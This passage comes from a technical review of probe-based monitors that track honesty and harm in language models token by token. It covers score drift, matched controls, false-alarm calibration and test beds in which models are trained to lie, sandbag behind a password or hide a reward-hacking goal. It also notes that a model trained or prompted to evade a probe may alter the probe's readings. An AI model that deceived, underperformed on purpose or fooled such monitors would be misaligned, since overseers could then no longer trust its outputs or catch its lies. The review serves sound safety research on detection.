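The position of the peak added something that its height did not. In a separate run of 100 responses from the Llama model, accuracy depended on where instability peaked:

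| Position of the peak | Responses | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| First quarter | 57 | 46% |
| Second quarter | 29 | 35% |
| Second half | 14 | 14% |

Chen and colleagues call early instability "corrective" and late instability "destructive". An early peak in instability may mean that the model is choosing between approaches and still has time to settle on a good one, while a late peak leaves little time to recover. A plain mean would not show when the peak occurred.

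The evidence is thin because only 14 responses peaked late. Two of those were correct, so the true accuracy of late-peaking responses could plausibly be anywhere from 4% to 40%. The direction of cause is also unclear, since a late peak might only show that the model is unsure of the number it is about to give. To check whether the effect came only from a lack of remaining time, Chen and colleagues located the highest peak within a fixed early window and found the same ordering.

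Yuan and colleagues found that deceptive recommendations settle later than honest ones. This would fit a similar pattern for honesty, but nobody has tested for that pattern with a probe. A model that planned to lie from the start might show no late instability. Chen and colleagues ran into the equivalent problem on a set of logic questions, where the models were mostly wrong without wavering and higher instability was associated with correct answers.

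### Training a monitor to fire early

Training labels can also depend on token order. *AERIC* (2026) presents a monitor for dialogue that is harmful without being openly toxic, such as politely worded but dangerous advice. One of its three scores, the hazard score, is trained on labels that are positive only if harm begins within the next H tokens. Tokens after the onset aren't labeled positive, so the labels mark upcoming harm rather than harm already in the text.

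The second score detects safe, supportive replies and makes an alarm less likely. The third measures how far the hidden state has moved from the prompt in an unsafe direction, and is trained on pairs of safe and unsafe replies to the same prompt. The monitor combines the three at each token and smooths the result with an EWMA that gives the newest value a weight of 0.3.

With hidden states from Qwen3-8B, the AUROCs were 0.714 and 0.858 on two sets of finished dialogues. Qwen3Guard-Stream, a separate safety model that also checks text as it appears, scored 0.683 and 0.822, but the confidence intervals overlap on both sets. These comparisons don't isolate the value of order either, because they use the last value of the exponentially weighted moving average, in which the final seven tokens have 92% of the weight. Changing the amount of smoothing made little difference.

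To test how early the monitor fires, the study gave two models harmful requests and set the monitor's threshold so that at most 10% of safe calibration responses would trigger it. The monitor fired within the first 64 tokens on 47 to 74% of the requests, depending on the model and the request set. Stopping at that point would have withheld an average of 24 to 42 tokens per response.

But these test sets contain only requests, so they don't mark where harm begins in the reply. An alarm at token 40 could come before the harm, after it or during a refusal. A high AUROC doesn't show that a probe gives early warning. *Detection Is Not Early Warning* studied repetition loops and found that probes at every layer of one model had an AUROC above 0.96, but the best layer flagged seven times as many of the 256 tokens before a loop began as the worst layer did.

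## When the score drifts, has the model's honesty changed?

Sliding windows, change-point tests, temporal rules and trajectory features can all detect that a score has moved, but they can't determine why. Suppose an honesty probe's score climbs from 0.2 to 0.8 over 200 tokens and stays there. The model may have become dishonest, but at least three other explanations fit the curve.

| Explanation | Observation that would support it |
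|---|---|
| The model became dishonest | Forced answers or resampled endings turn deceptive at about the same token, while honest responses with similar wording keep low scores |
| The topic, tone or token position changed | Honest responses on that topic, in that tone or at that position also score high |
| The probe's direction lost its meaning as the context grew | At that point in the text, the probe no longer ranks known lies above known honest statements on the same subject |
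| The model is describing dishonesty without practising it | High scores coincide with a quoted, translated or discussed lie, while the model's own claims still match its beliefs |

A probe's score can drift for more than one reason at once. For example, a model that starts lying about a car's brakes has also changed the subject to brakes, and either change could move the score. The score can also stay flat when honesty changes, because a model trained or prompted to evade the probe may alter the probe's readings.

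### Topic, tone and position

A probe learns whatever separates its training examples, which may be style. In *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026), probes trained on narrow sets of honest and deceptive pairs appeared to rely on hedging, shorter responses and changes in register. The score could therefore rise during an honest response that opens with plain facts and closes with caveats. Probes trained on more varied styles learned features that generalized better, so the hidden states seem to contain some information about deception besides style.

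The same work also makes it less likely that the score rises simply because the model becomes less certain. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the correlation between the probe's score and entropy was sometimes positive and sometimes negative. Removing all variation related to entropy from the hidden states hardly changed the AUROC.

Position alone can also move a score, which is why Ettifouri and colleagues compared scores only at similar positions.

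### Reading the situation instead of the action

A probe can also respond to the circumstances in which a model might misbehave, whatever the model then does. Fomin, David and LeVi, in *Internal-State Probes Read the Situation, Not the Action*, tested whether internal readings can identify harmful text or tool use before the model generates it. Their targets were harmful and misaligned actions in general, not dishonesty. They tried three methods, each on a different family of models:

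| Model | Internal reading | What it picked up | Result of a stricter check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | Direction separating a fine-tuned version from the base model | Which of the two models was running (AUROC 1.000) | Never crossed its alarm threshold, even where the model continued unsafe text |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Probes at the last token of an unsafe opening that researchers had placed in the reply | The subject area of the prompt (AUROC 0.999) | Predicted the model's later behaviour with an AUROC of at most 0.801 |
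| Gemma-3-27B | Directions for emotion concepts, in a scenario where the model can commit blackmail | Emotions that made sense in context | Could not separate two versions of the scenario before their text differed |

The Qwen direction stayed below its threshold in all 143 audited contexts from before the assistant's turn, and in all 342 cases where the model continued from an unsafe opening. So although the direction separated two models perfectly, it did not predict what either would do next.

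In the Llama results, which are the most relevant to a drifting score, behaviour probes reached an AUROC of 0.801, but the best one was only 5.1 percentage points more accurate than always guessing the more common outcome. When Fomin and colleagues trained probes on one subject area and tested them on another, the transfer brought no benefit in five of the six combinations. The subject area was much easier to detect than the coming behaviour, so a probe trained on examples where the two go together could detect mostly the subject. Its score would then rise when a user mentions a lost bonus, whether or not the model goes on to lie about it.

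Two versions of the scenario given to Gemma shared the same opening. The model's hidden states were indistinguishable until the texts first differed, as they should be in a model that processes text from left to right. Any later gap between the two curves therefore began with a difference in the input text. Fomin and colleagues also changed the model's behaviour by adding emotion directions to its hidden states, but the effect looked less specific to emotion once they compared it with adding directions for cats, weather, sports and geography.

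These negative results cover only three methods, so they don't rule out a probe that predicts actions. But they raise the standard of evidence, including for Li and colleagues' detector of deception in agents, whose signal might also reflect the agent's situation.

### Describing a lie without telling one

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues had already noticed that their deception probe sometimes responds to the topic of deception. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, tested this with two of those probes, one trained on instructed pairs and one on role-playing scenarios. They wrote test cases that resemble deception on the surface but contain no intent to deceive:

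- sarcasm, and replies to prompts that ask for "wrong answers only"
- characters with limited knowledge, such as an alien or a medieval peasant
- deceptive lines that the model recites as an actor, translates or paraphrases

The probes often had high false-positive rates on these cases. Recital and translation are the clearest examples of describing dishonesty without practising it. A translator who translates "I never touched the money" into French has not lied, even if the original speaker did. The label "honest" is more debatable for "wrong answers only", because the model probably represents its answers as false. A high score on those answers would be correct for a probe that detects false statements, but not for one that detects intent to mislead. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) also treats role play as a source of failures.

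When the model quotes a lie, the score should rise where the quotation starts and fall where it ends. A reviewer could check this against the text, but the check doesn't help when the whole response is a translation or a scene from a play.

### Does the direction keep its meaning?

The probe's weight vector w is fixed, but the hidden states it is applied to depend on all the earlier context. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) examined what happens to a direction like w as a conversation develops. They studied factuality, which is closer to truthfulness than to honesty, mainly in Gemma 3 27B.

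They trained a logistic regression on yes/no questions, using the hidden state at the answer token. Every question appeared with both answers, so the researchers could compare the raw value φ for the factual answer a⁺ with the value for the non-factual answer a⁻:

margin = Σ [φ(q, a⁺) − φ(q, a⁻)], summed over all questions q

A positive margin means factual answers score higher overall, and a negative margin means non-factual answers do. If a question's factual answer moved from 2 to 0 while its non-factual answer moved from −1 to 2, the question's contribution to the margin would go from 3 to −2.

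In a warm-up experiment, the user declared it "opposite day" and asked for reversed answers. After the instruction and two examples, the margin on science questions turned negative. A direction for ethics flipped too. One possible reason is that the direction had always represented the answer the model was expected to give, rather than facts. Lampinen and colleagues therefore added opposite-day examples to the training data to find a direction that stayed correct in both settings.

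This sturdier direction still flipped in longer conversations. In one, taken from earlier research, a model discusses its own consciousness. In another, it explains the spiritual power of chakras and eventually describes itself as a god. The table shows how often Gemma answered questions correctly without any conversation and after one, along with what happened to the factuality direction:

| Questions | Correct without a conversation | Correct afterwards | Order of factual and non-factual answers |
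|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0% | 95.0% after either conversation | Roughly preserved |
| Consciousness | 86.4% | 36.4% | Reversed |
| Chakras | 77.8% | 0% | Reversed |

The researchers inserted finished scripts into these conversations as if Gemma had written its side. A live version of the consciousness conversation gave similar results. When a script had two copies of a model argue about whether they were conscious, the readings switched back and forth with the side Gemma was playing. Scripts in which the model wrote science-fiction stories for the user changed the readings much less.

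The flips were somewhat weaker in the 12-billion-parameter Gemma, and the 4-billion-parameter one showed little change. The opposite-day result also held in Qwen3 14B, but Lampinen and colleagues could not test that model on the longer conversations because it answered the consciousness questions at close to chance even without a preceding conversation.

They think the model adapts to a role rather than changing what it believes. In a further exchange that supports this, the user announced that the chakra conversation had been an evaluation, and the model criticised its own earlier replies. The margin on chakra questions moved substantially back towards the correct order but did not become positive.

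If a deception probe behaved like this direction, it would give false claims about chakras low scores late in the conversation, so its score could fall even while the model was lying. The experiments measured the direction between conversation turns, on answers the researchers had inserted, so they don't show a flip within one generation. But a flip could plausibly also happen within a response in which the model gradually takes on a character.

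The results also complicate the first table's test for this explanation. A researcher who checked the probe with general science facts late in the chakra conversation would have found it working normally, so the test statements have to concern the subject of the conversation.

### What the training instruction contributes

In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) measured how much a deception probe's performance depends on the wording of the honest and deceptive instructions in its training pairs. They trained 2,000 probes on Gemma 2 9B, varying the instructions, layer, set of facts and tokens used, then divided the variance in AUROC among these choices. They repeated the analysis on Llama 3.3 70B.

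| Choice | Share of variance, Gemma | Share of variance, Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction pair | 70.6% | 71.0% |
| Layer | 2.7% | 5.8% |
| Set of facts | 2.5% | 4.5% |
| Tokens used | 0.6% | 0.3% |

Their instructions covered 16 types of deception, such as white lies, concealment and bluffing, as well as different wordings of the general request. The best instruction pair depended on the test. On questions from the MASK benchmark where the model knew the facts, the standard pair gave an AUROC of 0.374, while a pair about lying under pressure gave 0.697. Averaged over ten datasets, the standard probe reached 0.689 and the best single probe 0.721. Picking the best type of deception for each dataset gave 0.797, but that figure is optimistic because the researchers picked after seeing the results.

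In one example, two probes classified the same answer differently. The model was told to play a Boeing spokesperson and protect the company, even if that meant leaving things out. An airline executive asked whether Boeing had known about software problems before the 737 MAX crashes, and the model answered truthfully. The standard probe flagged the answer as deceptive, while a probe trained on instructions about overt lies classified it as honest. Natarajan and colleagues suggest that the standard probe may classify true statements as deceptive when the role calls for a lie.

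The 70.6% figure describes differences between probes over whole datasets, not how much of the movement in a single curve comes from the training instruction. The 0.6% for tokens comes from comparing groups such as the first five or first ten tokens of a response, so it doesn't show that position is unimportant within a trajectory.

A curve drawn with one probe shows only how closely the hidden states resemble one kind of instructed deception. The standard probe had an AUROC of 0.374, so it scored an honest response higher than a deceptive one about 63% of the time. If that also held from token to token, a rising curve on this kind of question would be weak evidence of honesty. An error band that reflected only noise in the scores, and not the choice of probe, would not show this problem.

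### Expected answers and refitted probes

Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, explains how a probe can point the wrong way. In a simple game, the system prompt states a secret bit, 0 or 1. The model should report the bit correctly to an ally and report the opposite to a rival. For allies, the true bit and the expected answer are always the same. A probe trained only on conversations with allies therefore gets identical labels for both, and its training data doesn't determine which one it learns.

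For rivals, the truth and the expected answer are always opposites, so the probe's AUROCs for the two add up to 1. Jayabahu used rewards to train Gemma-2-9B until it lied to rivals in every test. At the final layer, the probe trained on conversations with allies scored 0.006 for the truth, so it ranked nearly every pair backwards. A probe trained on conversations with both allies and rivals scored 1.000 on the same hidden states, so they still contained the information. However, this probe had about twice as many training examples and may only have read a copy of the bit from the prompt.

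The flips that Lampinen and colleagues found could have a similar cause, since the direction may follow the answer that fits the role. Adding opposite-day examples separated truth from expected answers in one setting, but evidently not in all of them.

In a second experiment, Jayabahu tested Llama-3.1-8B with 14 variants of the system prompt and trained a new probe for each. The probes' AUROCs on conversations with rivals ranged from 0.080 to 1.000, as if some prompts had reversed the model's representation of the truth. But a single fixed probe, trained on a reference prompt, scored between 0.875 and 1.000 on all 14. On one variant the new probe scored 0.080 and the fixed one 0.986, although both classified held-out conversations with allies perfectly. Someone who trained separate probes for early and late tokens could likewise mistake a difference between the probes for drift in the model.

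Keeping one probe fixed is not always better. In a harder version of the game, the model had to work out the bit by comparing two quantities. A probe carried over from the simple version scored as low as 0.282, while a newly trained one reached 1.000. Jayabahu recommends reporting results from both probes. All of these results are for single-token answers, where the target is the true value of the bit.

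### Sensitivity without specificity

Research on fine-tuning raises the same question of whether movement along a named direction reflects a change in the property the direction is named after. Fine-tuning changes a model's weights, whereas during decoding the weights stay the same and only the text grows.

In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B and Llama 3.1 8B on 6,000 medical questions. The share of subtly harmful answers ranged from 0% to 100%. Kaplan then measured how far each model's hidden states had moved along directions for seven traits, including honesty and power-seeking.

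The readings were sensitive to the share of harmful answers in the training data. In Qwen, when a quarter of the answers were harmful, the honesty reading moved 19% of the way from its value in the model trained on entirely correct answers to its value in the model trained on entirely harmful ones. It moved 42% of the way when half were harmful and 66% when three quarters were.

These shifts were not specific to harmful training, however. Training Qwen on only correct answers also shifted its power-seeking reading, by about twice as much as harmful answers added. Yet the model trained on correct answers did not behave any less aligned. Comparing the model trained on harmful answers with the original would have mixed the two effects. Isolating the effect of harmful content required comparing it with the model trained on correct answers to the same questions.

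Kaplan also repeated some of the training with a different random seed. The honesty reading changed by 12% of its full shift, and the readings for some other traits changed by about 20%. Choosing different test prompts changed the readings by only 1 to 3%, so error bars based on prompts alone would be much too narrow.

However, a reading that disagrees with the text may still be right. When Qwen reasoned before answering, the version trained on three-quarters harmful advice showed no detectable change on questions about self-interest. With reasoning switched off, the same version gave the aligned answer 30 percentage points less often than the version trained on correct advice. Kaplan's internal readings reflected a real change that didn't show in the reasoned answers.

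### Matched honest controls

For a token-level probe, the equivalent of Kaplan's baseline is a set of honest responses that match the suspicious one in topic, tone and length. Suppose the suspicious response's score rises from 0.2 to 0.8, while the matched honest responses rise from 0.2 to 0.6 over the same token positions. Honest text then shows 0.4 of the 0.6-point rise, and only the remaining 0.2 needs another explanation.

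The best match uses identical words, as in Bajwa and Poesio's example of the sales assistant who says that a T-shirt is polyester. But the two prompts there differ both in the shirt's fabric and in the reward for selling it. Four prompts would separate these factors:

| | No reward | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Shirt contains no cotton | Honest | Honest |
| Shirt contains cotton | False claim | False claim |

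A probe that detects the false claim should score high across the bottom row. If it scores high down the right-hand column instead, it is responding to the temptation. Swapping the fabrics in half the prompts would also stop the probe from relying on the word "cotton". This design doesn't test what the model would have written on its own, because the researchers supply the reply.

Gupta and colleagues also recommend negative controls, such as hallucinations and sarcasm, in which the text is false but not deceptive. When a score drifts upward, these controls would show how much of the rise comes from falsehood alone.

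### Several probes

Running several probes on the same tokens takes little compute, and differences between their scores are informative. If the standard probe's score rises while the score for overt lies stays flat, the response may resemble the Boeing case. Natarajan and colleagues also trained probes on instructions about non-deceptive behaviour, including jokes and role play, and these probes' scores formed a separate cluster. If a role-play probe's score rises along with the deception probe's, the model may only be playing a character.

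Agreement between probes is weaker evidence when their scores are highly correlated. Probes for evasion, exaggeration, forgery, white lies and two similar categories had correlations of 0.84 or more with one another, so six matching curves from this group would be little more evidence than one. Probes for bluffing, concealment, overt lies and related types had correlations of about 0.53, which means one probe's scores account for only about 28% of the variance in another's. Agreement between these probes is therefore stronger evidence. Each additional probe also adds another chance of a false alarm.

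Matching a probe to a known type of deception helps, but not reliably. In artificial tests of the 16 types, the matching probe beat the standard one in 12 cases and ranked among the top three in eight.

### Testing the direction by intervention

Controls and extra probes show what a score correlates with. To test whether the direction affects the model's behaviour, a researcher can change the hidden state and see what the model does next. Suppose the raw value has risen from z₀ to z at some token. The smallest change that restores it is

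h′ = h − (z − z₀) · w / ‖w‖²

because w·h′ + b then equals z₀ again. The researcher could let the model finish many times from h and from h′ and compare the shares of deceptive endings. The same comparison with random vectors of equal length would show whether any disturbance has this effect, a check missing from Li and colleagues' steering of agents. Directions for unrelated concepts, like Fomin and colleagues' cats and weather, make a stricter control.

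The intervention has to take place where the drift occurs. Lampinen and colleagues found a direction that biased Gemma towards answering "Yes" when there was no earlier conversation. Adding the same direction biased it towards "No" after the chakra conversation, but still towards "Yes" after the consciousness conversation. An intervention that works at the start of a response therefore may not have the same effect 1,000 tokens later.

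A more accurate truth probe also doesn't always give more control over a model's answers. In one test, Jayabahu instructed Gemma to deceive rivals and added directions from two truth probes at various strengths. When the secret bit was 1, the share of truthful answers ranged from 37% to 52% with the more accurate probe's direction and from 16% to 93% with the less accurate probe's direction. Even that larger effect might be only a general push towards one of the two answers. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026) also reports differences between detecting deception and controlling it.

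If removing the rise makes deceptive endings much rarer and the control vectors don't, the direction probably plays some part in the deception. If deceptive endings stay as common, the result is harder to interpret because, as Gupta and colleagues point out, a direction can predict a behaviour without causing it. That result weakens a claim about mechanism, but the probe may still be useful as a detector.

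## How should a temporal honesty monitor be calibrated and tested?

A monitor that checks its score at every token has hundreds of chances per response to raise a false alarm. If each honest token had a 1% chance of crossing the alarm threshold, independently of the others, the probability of at least one false alarm in a 500-token response would be 1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or 99.3%. Lowering that probability to 1% would require a rate of about 0.002% per token. A false-alarm rate of 1% is therefore hard to interpret without knowing whether it applies to tokens or to responses.

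### The false-alarm budget

Correlation changes these figures because false high readings tend to come in runs, and a run of ten high readings falsely flags only one response. The table assumes that 1% of honest tokens score high and varies only the length of the runs.

| Average run of false high readings | Chance of a false alarm in 500 tokens | Per-token rate that gives 1% per response |
|---|---|---|
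| Independent tokens | 99.3% | 0.002% |
| 5 tokens | 64% | 0.01% |
| 50 tokens | 10% | 0.09% |

Nobody knows which row describes an honesty probe. Honest responses also differ from one another. A recipe may never score high, while an honest discussion of fraud may score high from start to finish. It is safer to skip the formula and set the threshold on whole responses:

1. Run the complete monitor, including any smoothing, persistence rule or reset, on honest responses that played no part in training.
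2. Record the highest value the alarm statistic reaches in each response.
3. Choose the threshold that 1% of these values exceed.

Each response contributes one number, so correlation between its tokens no longer matters. But the calibration responses must resemble those the monitor will run on, particularly in length, since longer responses have more chances to trigger an alarm. TrajGuard set its threshold from single scores, which probably explains why it raised so many false alarms per response when run without its judge.

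Small samples leave the false alarm rate very uncertain. A monitor that raises no false alarms in 300 honest responses could still have a true rate of 1%. Ten false alarms in 1,000 responses are consistent with a rate anywhere from 0.5% to 1.8%.

Even a false-alarm rate of 1% per response may be too high. Suppose one response in 1,000 is dishonest and the monitor catches 90% of those. In 100,000 responses, it would raise 90 correct alarms and 999 false ones, so only 8% of its alarms would be correct. If the false-alarm rate were 0.1% and the detection rate stayed the same, 47% of alarms would be correct. The choice of false-alarm rate should therefore start with how many alarms reviewers can check.

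### Three kinds of label

Testing a temporal monitor takes more than a list of honest and dishonest responses.

| Label | What it allows a tester to measure |
|---|---|
| Whether the response is dishonest | False alarms and missed lies per response |
| Where the dishonesty begins | Detection delay and missed onsets |
| How long it lasts | Whether the monitor separates stable states from transient ones |

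Suppose the alarm goes off at token 40 of a dishonest response. If the lie begins at token 35, the monitor detected it after five tokens. If the lie begins at token 200, the alarm was probably an accident, but a test that only labels whole responses as honest or dishonest would count it as a success.

Deception could reasonably be said to begin at the first token of the false assertion, which a reader who knows what the model believes can mark in the text. It could also be said to begin at the point from which the model will almost certainly go on to deceive, and finding that point requires the kind of resampling Merrill and Srivastava used. The two points may be several sentences apart, so a tester has to choose one before looking at the scores.

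A 2026 benchmark of nine reasoning-interpretation tasks includes a strict rule for labelling by resampling, though it wasn't designed for honesty. To label whether Qwen3-32B was about to stop reasoning in one task, Ivanova, Tyagi and colleagues generated 50 continuations from each candidate point and kept the point only if at least 45 agreed. An honesty version could require at least 45 deceptive endings out of 50 to label a point deceptive. The rule makes the labels reliable but discards uncertain points, which probably cluster around the onset of dishonesty. The tester would then know only that dishonesty began somewhere between the last clearly honest point and the first clearly deceptive one.

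Word-level labels for hallucination already exist. *Temporal Multi-Signal Fusion for Token-Level Hallucination Detection* (Itkin, 2026) used the passages that people had marked in RAGTruth and counted a word as hallucinated if more than half of its characters fell inside one. The median passage was five tokens long. If lies are equally short, a definition of "stable" that requires ten tokens would classify most of them as transient.

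### Test beds of models known to lie

The best starting point for response labels is a set of five test beds from Anthropic. *Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques* (Wang, Treutlein and colleagues, November 2025) uses them to compare ways of detecting lies by Claude models. Two test beds use the ordinary Claude Sonnet 3.7, and the other three use models the researchers fine-tuned to lie or conceal knowledge.

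| Test bed | The lie | Evidence that the model knows better |
|---|---|---|
| Harm Pressure | Wrong multiple-choice answers when the user seems to intend harm | It answers correctly when the question is neutral |
| Password Lock | Wrong solutions to mathematics problems unless the prompt contains a password | It usually solves the same problems with the password |
| Secret Side Constraint | Denies knowing about an encrypted instruction | It follows such instructions |
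| Auditing game | Hides a trained goal of exploiting flaws in its reward system | It sometimes reveals the goal under other prompts |
| MASK | False statements in a role that rewards them | It answers truthfully without the pressure |

The labels in all five test beds apply to whole transcripts, so they don't mark where a lie begins or whether it lasts. In three of the test beds, another Claude model, given the relevant facts, judged whether the response was honest.

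Each answer in Harm Pressure is a single letter, which is too short to show drift. Password Lock would suit a temporal monitor better, because its worked solutions can start correctly and go wrong later. Someone could extend it by marking the first false step in each solution.

But its labels are also less certain, because a wrong solution may be an ordinary mistake. When Wang and colleagues had the model continue the conversation as the user, its output described 77% of the incorrect solutions as wrong, but also 40% of the correct ones.

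A probe's measured accuracy also depends on how lying is defined. The researchers count as a lie any statement the model believes to be false, even if the model doesn't intend to mislead and isn't representing the statement as false at that moment. This definition includes wrong answers given on request. It also includes lies that no probe could detect, because the hidden states don't represent the statements as false.

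### How the lie detectors fared

Asking the model in a separate context whether the transcript contained false statements gave an average AUROC of 0.82. Fine-tuning the model on examples of honest confession and then asking it with a special prompt worked best, raising the average to 0.88. Adding an honesty vector to the model's activations before asking lowered the average to 0.54.

Probes did worse than in earlier research when they were trained on instructed pairs, using the hidden states of Claude Haiku 3.5, and tested on Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' role-playing scenarios. Averaging the scores over the response gave an AUROC of 0.696, compared with 0.964 for the original probe on Llama. Training and testing on the last token alone gave 0.816 with the best settings.

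Averaging was therefore the weaker method here, unlike in the harmfulness results, so a temporal monitor should have to beat both methods. The researchers stopped work on probes after poor early results on MASK and the auditing game, and report no probe results for the other three test beds.

They also took the detectors that work by questioning the model and ran them on its answers to ordinary queries. Most detectors flagged around 5% of the answers, and some of those flags were correct because the answers contained real errors. Calibration data assumed to be honest can therefore include mislabeled responses. If 20 of 1,000 such responses contained lies, and those 20 had the highest scores, a threshold that only ten responses exceed would miss half of them.

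### Thousands of windows are not thousands of tests

A test set of 200 responses with 500 tokens each produces 100,000 token scores and almost as many sliding windows. Treating these as separate tests would make the results look far more certain than they are.

*When 10,000 Windows Are Not 10,000 Tests* (Shi, Zhang and Shi, 2026) measured the problem on motion-sensor recordings of people walking, sitting or climbing stairs. In its simulations, two classifiers were equally accurate, so a test at the 5% level should have found a difference 5% of the time.

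| Overlap between windows | False differences, windows treated as independent | With a correction for correlation over time |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5.4% | 5.9% |
| 50% | 8.5% | 5.5% |
| 75% | 16.9% | 7.2% |

On the real recordings, overlapping the windows by 75% produced nearly four times as many windows but only 1.75 to 1.94 times as much information. An honesty monitor's windows would usually overlap far more. For example, a 16-token window that moves one token at a time shares 94% of its tokens with the next window.

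The error was much larger when the claim concerned people outside the test set. In a simulation where people differed from one another, treating windows as independent led to detecting a nonexistent difference 72.4% of the time. Correcting for correlation over time only reduced this to 66.2%, because windows from the same person still shared that person's habits. Comparing one value per person reduced it to 5.5%.

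For an honesty monitor, the response takes the place of the person. Suppose any two tokens of the same response have a correlation of ρ in whether they trigger a false alarm. For estimating the average rate, N tokens from responses of m tokens each are then worth

N / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With ρ = 0.1, the 100,000 tokens are worth about 2,000, and with ρ = 0.5 about 400.

The remedy is to resample whole responses, keeping each response's tokens together. The tester draws 200 responses at random from the original 200, allowing repeats, and recalculates the result. After a few thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the results form a 95% confidence interval. To compare two monitors, the tester should use the same draws for both. If ten responses come from the same scenario, the tester should resample whole scenarios instead.

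The choice of unit can change the result as well as its uncertainty. Itkin's hallucination detector had an AUROC of 0.840 over tokens and 0.795 over examples. Per-token accuracy would be an even worse measure, because a monitor that never raised an alarm would be right at almost every token.

### What a temporal claim has to beat

A monitor can do well on all these measures without using time at all. Four comparisons test for simpler explanations:

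| Comparison | Explanation it tests |
|---|---|
| Mean score of the same probe | The probe is good, and any way of combining its scores would do |
| A classifier that reads only the text | The wording gives the lie away |
| The same scores in shuffled order | Only the values matter, in any order |
| The same scores shifted in time | The general pattern matters, but its timing doesn't |

The mean is the easiest comparison to run, and it can remove most of an apparent gain, as it did for the two Gemma models in Chrabąszcz and colleagues' study of harmful responses.

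### Text-only classifiers

The benchmark by Ivanova and colleagues shows why the text-only comparison matters. They trained several kinds of probe on the hidden states of reasoning models and compared them with GPT-5.2, which was given the text of the same reasoning. They also included TF-IDF, a method that uses only the text. It counts words, gives more weight to those that are rare elsewhere, and ignores their order.

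On unfamiliar data, only TF-IDF and an attention probe, which learns how much weight to give each token, scored significantly above chance on average over the seven main tasks. TF-IDF and all the probes had higher averages than the GPT-5.2 monitors, although seven tasks are too few for a firm ranking.

The task closest to honesty is detecting whether a model agreed with a user because the user had stated a preference. Linear probes did well on moral dilemmas like those in their training data. On a new task, judging whether comments were sarcastic, the probes and GPT-5.2 fell to chance, while TF-IDF's performance dropped the least. A classifier that used only the model's uncertainty about its answer reached an AUROC of 0.83 there, so uncertainty should be one of the baselines.

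The text alone isn't always enough. In predicting whether the model would soon stop reasoning, the probes had AUROCs above 0.90 on unfamiliar data, while GPT-5.2 did worse than chance. A probe that beats the text-only classifier by that much has detected something a reader would miss.

Shortcuts in the data can inflate any method's score. In another task, the prompt contained a professor's suggested answer, and the monitor had to tell whether the model had simply followed it. In early versions where the suggestion could be wrong, monitors exceeded an AUROC of 0.96, often by checking whether the model's answer was correct. Ivanova's team then removed this shortcut by making every suggestion correct. In the task about stopping, they also balanced the two classes within each 500-token length range.

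Each probe's threshold was chosen on validation data and left unchanged for the test on unfamiliar data. Several thresholds failed on that test, even though the probes' scores still ranked lies above honest text somewhat better than chance. On one task, an attention probe had an AUROC of 0.6, but its detection rate multiplied by its rate of correct rejections was close to zero, when guessing would give 0.25. A good AUROC on a new kind of lie therefore doesn't mean an alarm using the old threshold will work on it.

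### Shuffling the order

Itkin used shuffling to measure how much order contributes to detecting hallucinated tokens in RAGTruth. All four detectors used the same 33 features per token, none of them hidden states.

| Detector | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Logistic regression, each token separately | 0.730 |
| Neural network, each token separately | 0.765 |
| Recurrent network, tokens in random order | 0.791 |
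| Recurrent network, tokens in their true order | 0.840 |

True order accounts for 4.9 points of the 11-point difference between the first and last rows. Without the third row, a reader could easily credit the recurrent network's whole gain to temporal structure.

Some of the features are running averages and differences between neighbouring tokens, which contain information about order. If the researcher calculated these before shuffling, the figure of 4.9 points understates the value of order. But the network also reads the response in both directions, which a live monitor can't do. A version that read only forwards scored 0.802, barely above the shuffled network, although the shuffled network could draw on the whole response.

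Shuffling doesn't change statistics that ignore order, such as the overall mean and maximum, so a shuffling test can't be used to assess them. Chen and colleagues therefore applied their test to windowed statistics and the position of the peak in their study of unstable reasoning. For an honesty monitor, the test is suitable for window means, slopes and CUSUM.

A learned classifier needs retraining on the shuffled data. Otherwise it may fail only because the shuffled series differ from its training data. *Contextual trajectory and incremental contextual displacement* (2026) describes this test for a classifier that uses how a sentence's meaning develops word by word. If the classifier is still accurate after retraining on shuffled trajectories, it must be using something other than order, such as the presence of a particular word.

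The monitor should also be tested with shuffled labels. *Refit the Probe* trains control probes with the same capacity as the real ones on labels shuffled across whole sequences, and their accuracy stays at the baseline. A trajectory classifier with dozens of features and few lies to learn from should also fall to chance when its labels are random. The tester should shuffle labels between responses, not between tokens, so that the control preserves the length of each lie.

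### Shifting the scores in time

Full shuffling destroys every pattern in the order of the readings, including the similarity between neighbouring ones, so a drop in performance could mean only that high scores come in runs. *Heterogeneous Neural Predictivity from Language Models During Naturalistic Comprehension* (2026), which concerns the prediction of brain activity, uses controls that preserve more of the order. One shuffles blocks of items and keeps the order within each block. Another is a circular shift, which moves the whole series along and wraps the end round to the beginning.

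A circular shift keeps the same scores and nearly all of the correlation between neighbouring scores, but breaks their alignment with the text. Series B from the earlier examples steps up at token 8. Shifting it by four places moves its last four high scores to the start, so a four-token window mean would trigger the alarm at token 4, four tokens before the labelled onset. A monitor that appears to locate onsets just as well with shifted scores isn't locating them.

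Du and Ma (2026), in *What Simple Readouts Miss in Continuous Language Diffusion*, apply a similar set of controls to diffusion language models, which refine a whole text over many steps instead of adding one token at a time. Their target is text quality, measured by perplexity (how improbable another model finds the text). They use three altered versions of a signal recorded during generation:

- a delayed signal, with the same values at the wrong time
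- a clipped signal, without its highs and lows
- a random signal, with the same spread of values but no link to the sample it came from

In the smallest model, the peak of one internal signal had a rank correlation of −0.417 with perplexity, and tests with shuffled signals gave p-values of at most 0.005. In the largest model, the most informative part of the process moved to the middle. A timing rule that works on one model may therefore need changing for another.

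One of Du and Ma's signals rises as any text nears completion, so they also had to check whether it improved predictions only because it tracked progress. They compared samples at the same step and found that the signal still improved predictions, though with only 64 samples. An honesty monitor needs the same check, comparing outputs at the same token position.

### A compact test plan

1. **Fix the choices first.** Settle the probe, the alarm statistic, the meaning of onset and the number of tokens that count as lasting before looking at any test scores.
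2. **Set the threshold** on at least 1,000 honest responses, including honest controls matched to the lies in topic, tone and length. Leave it unchanged from then on.
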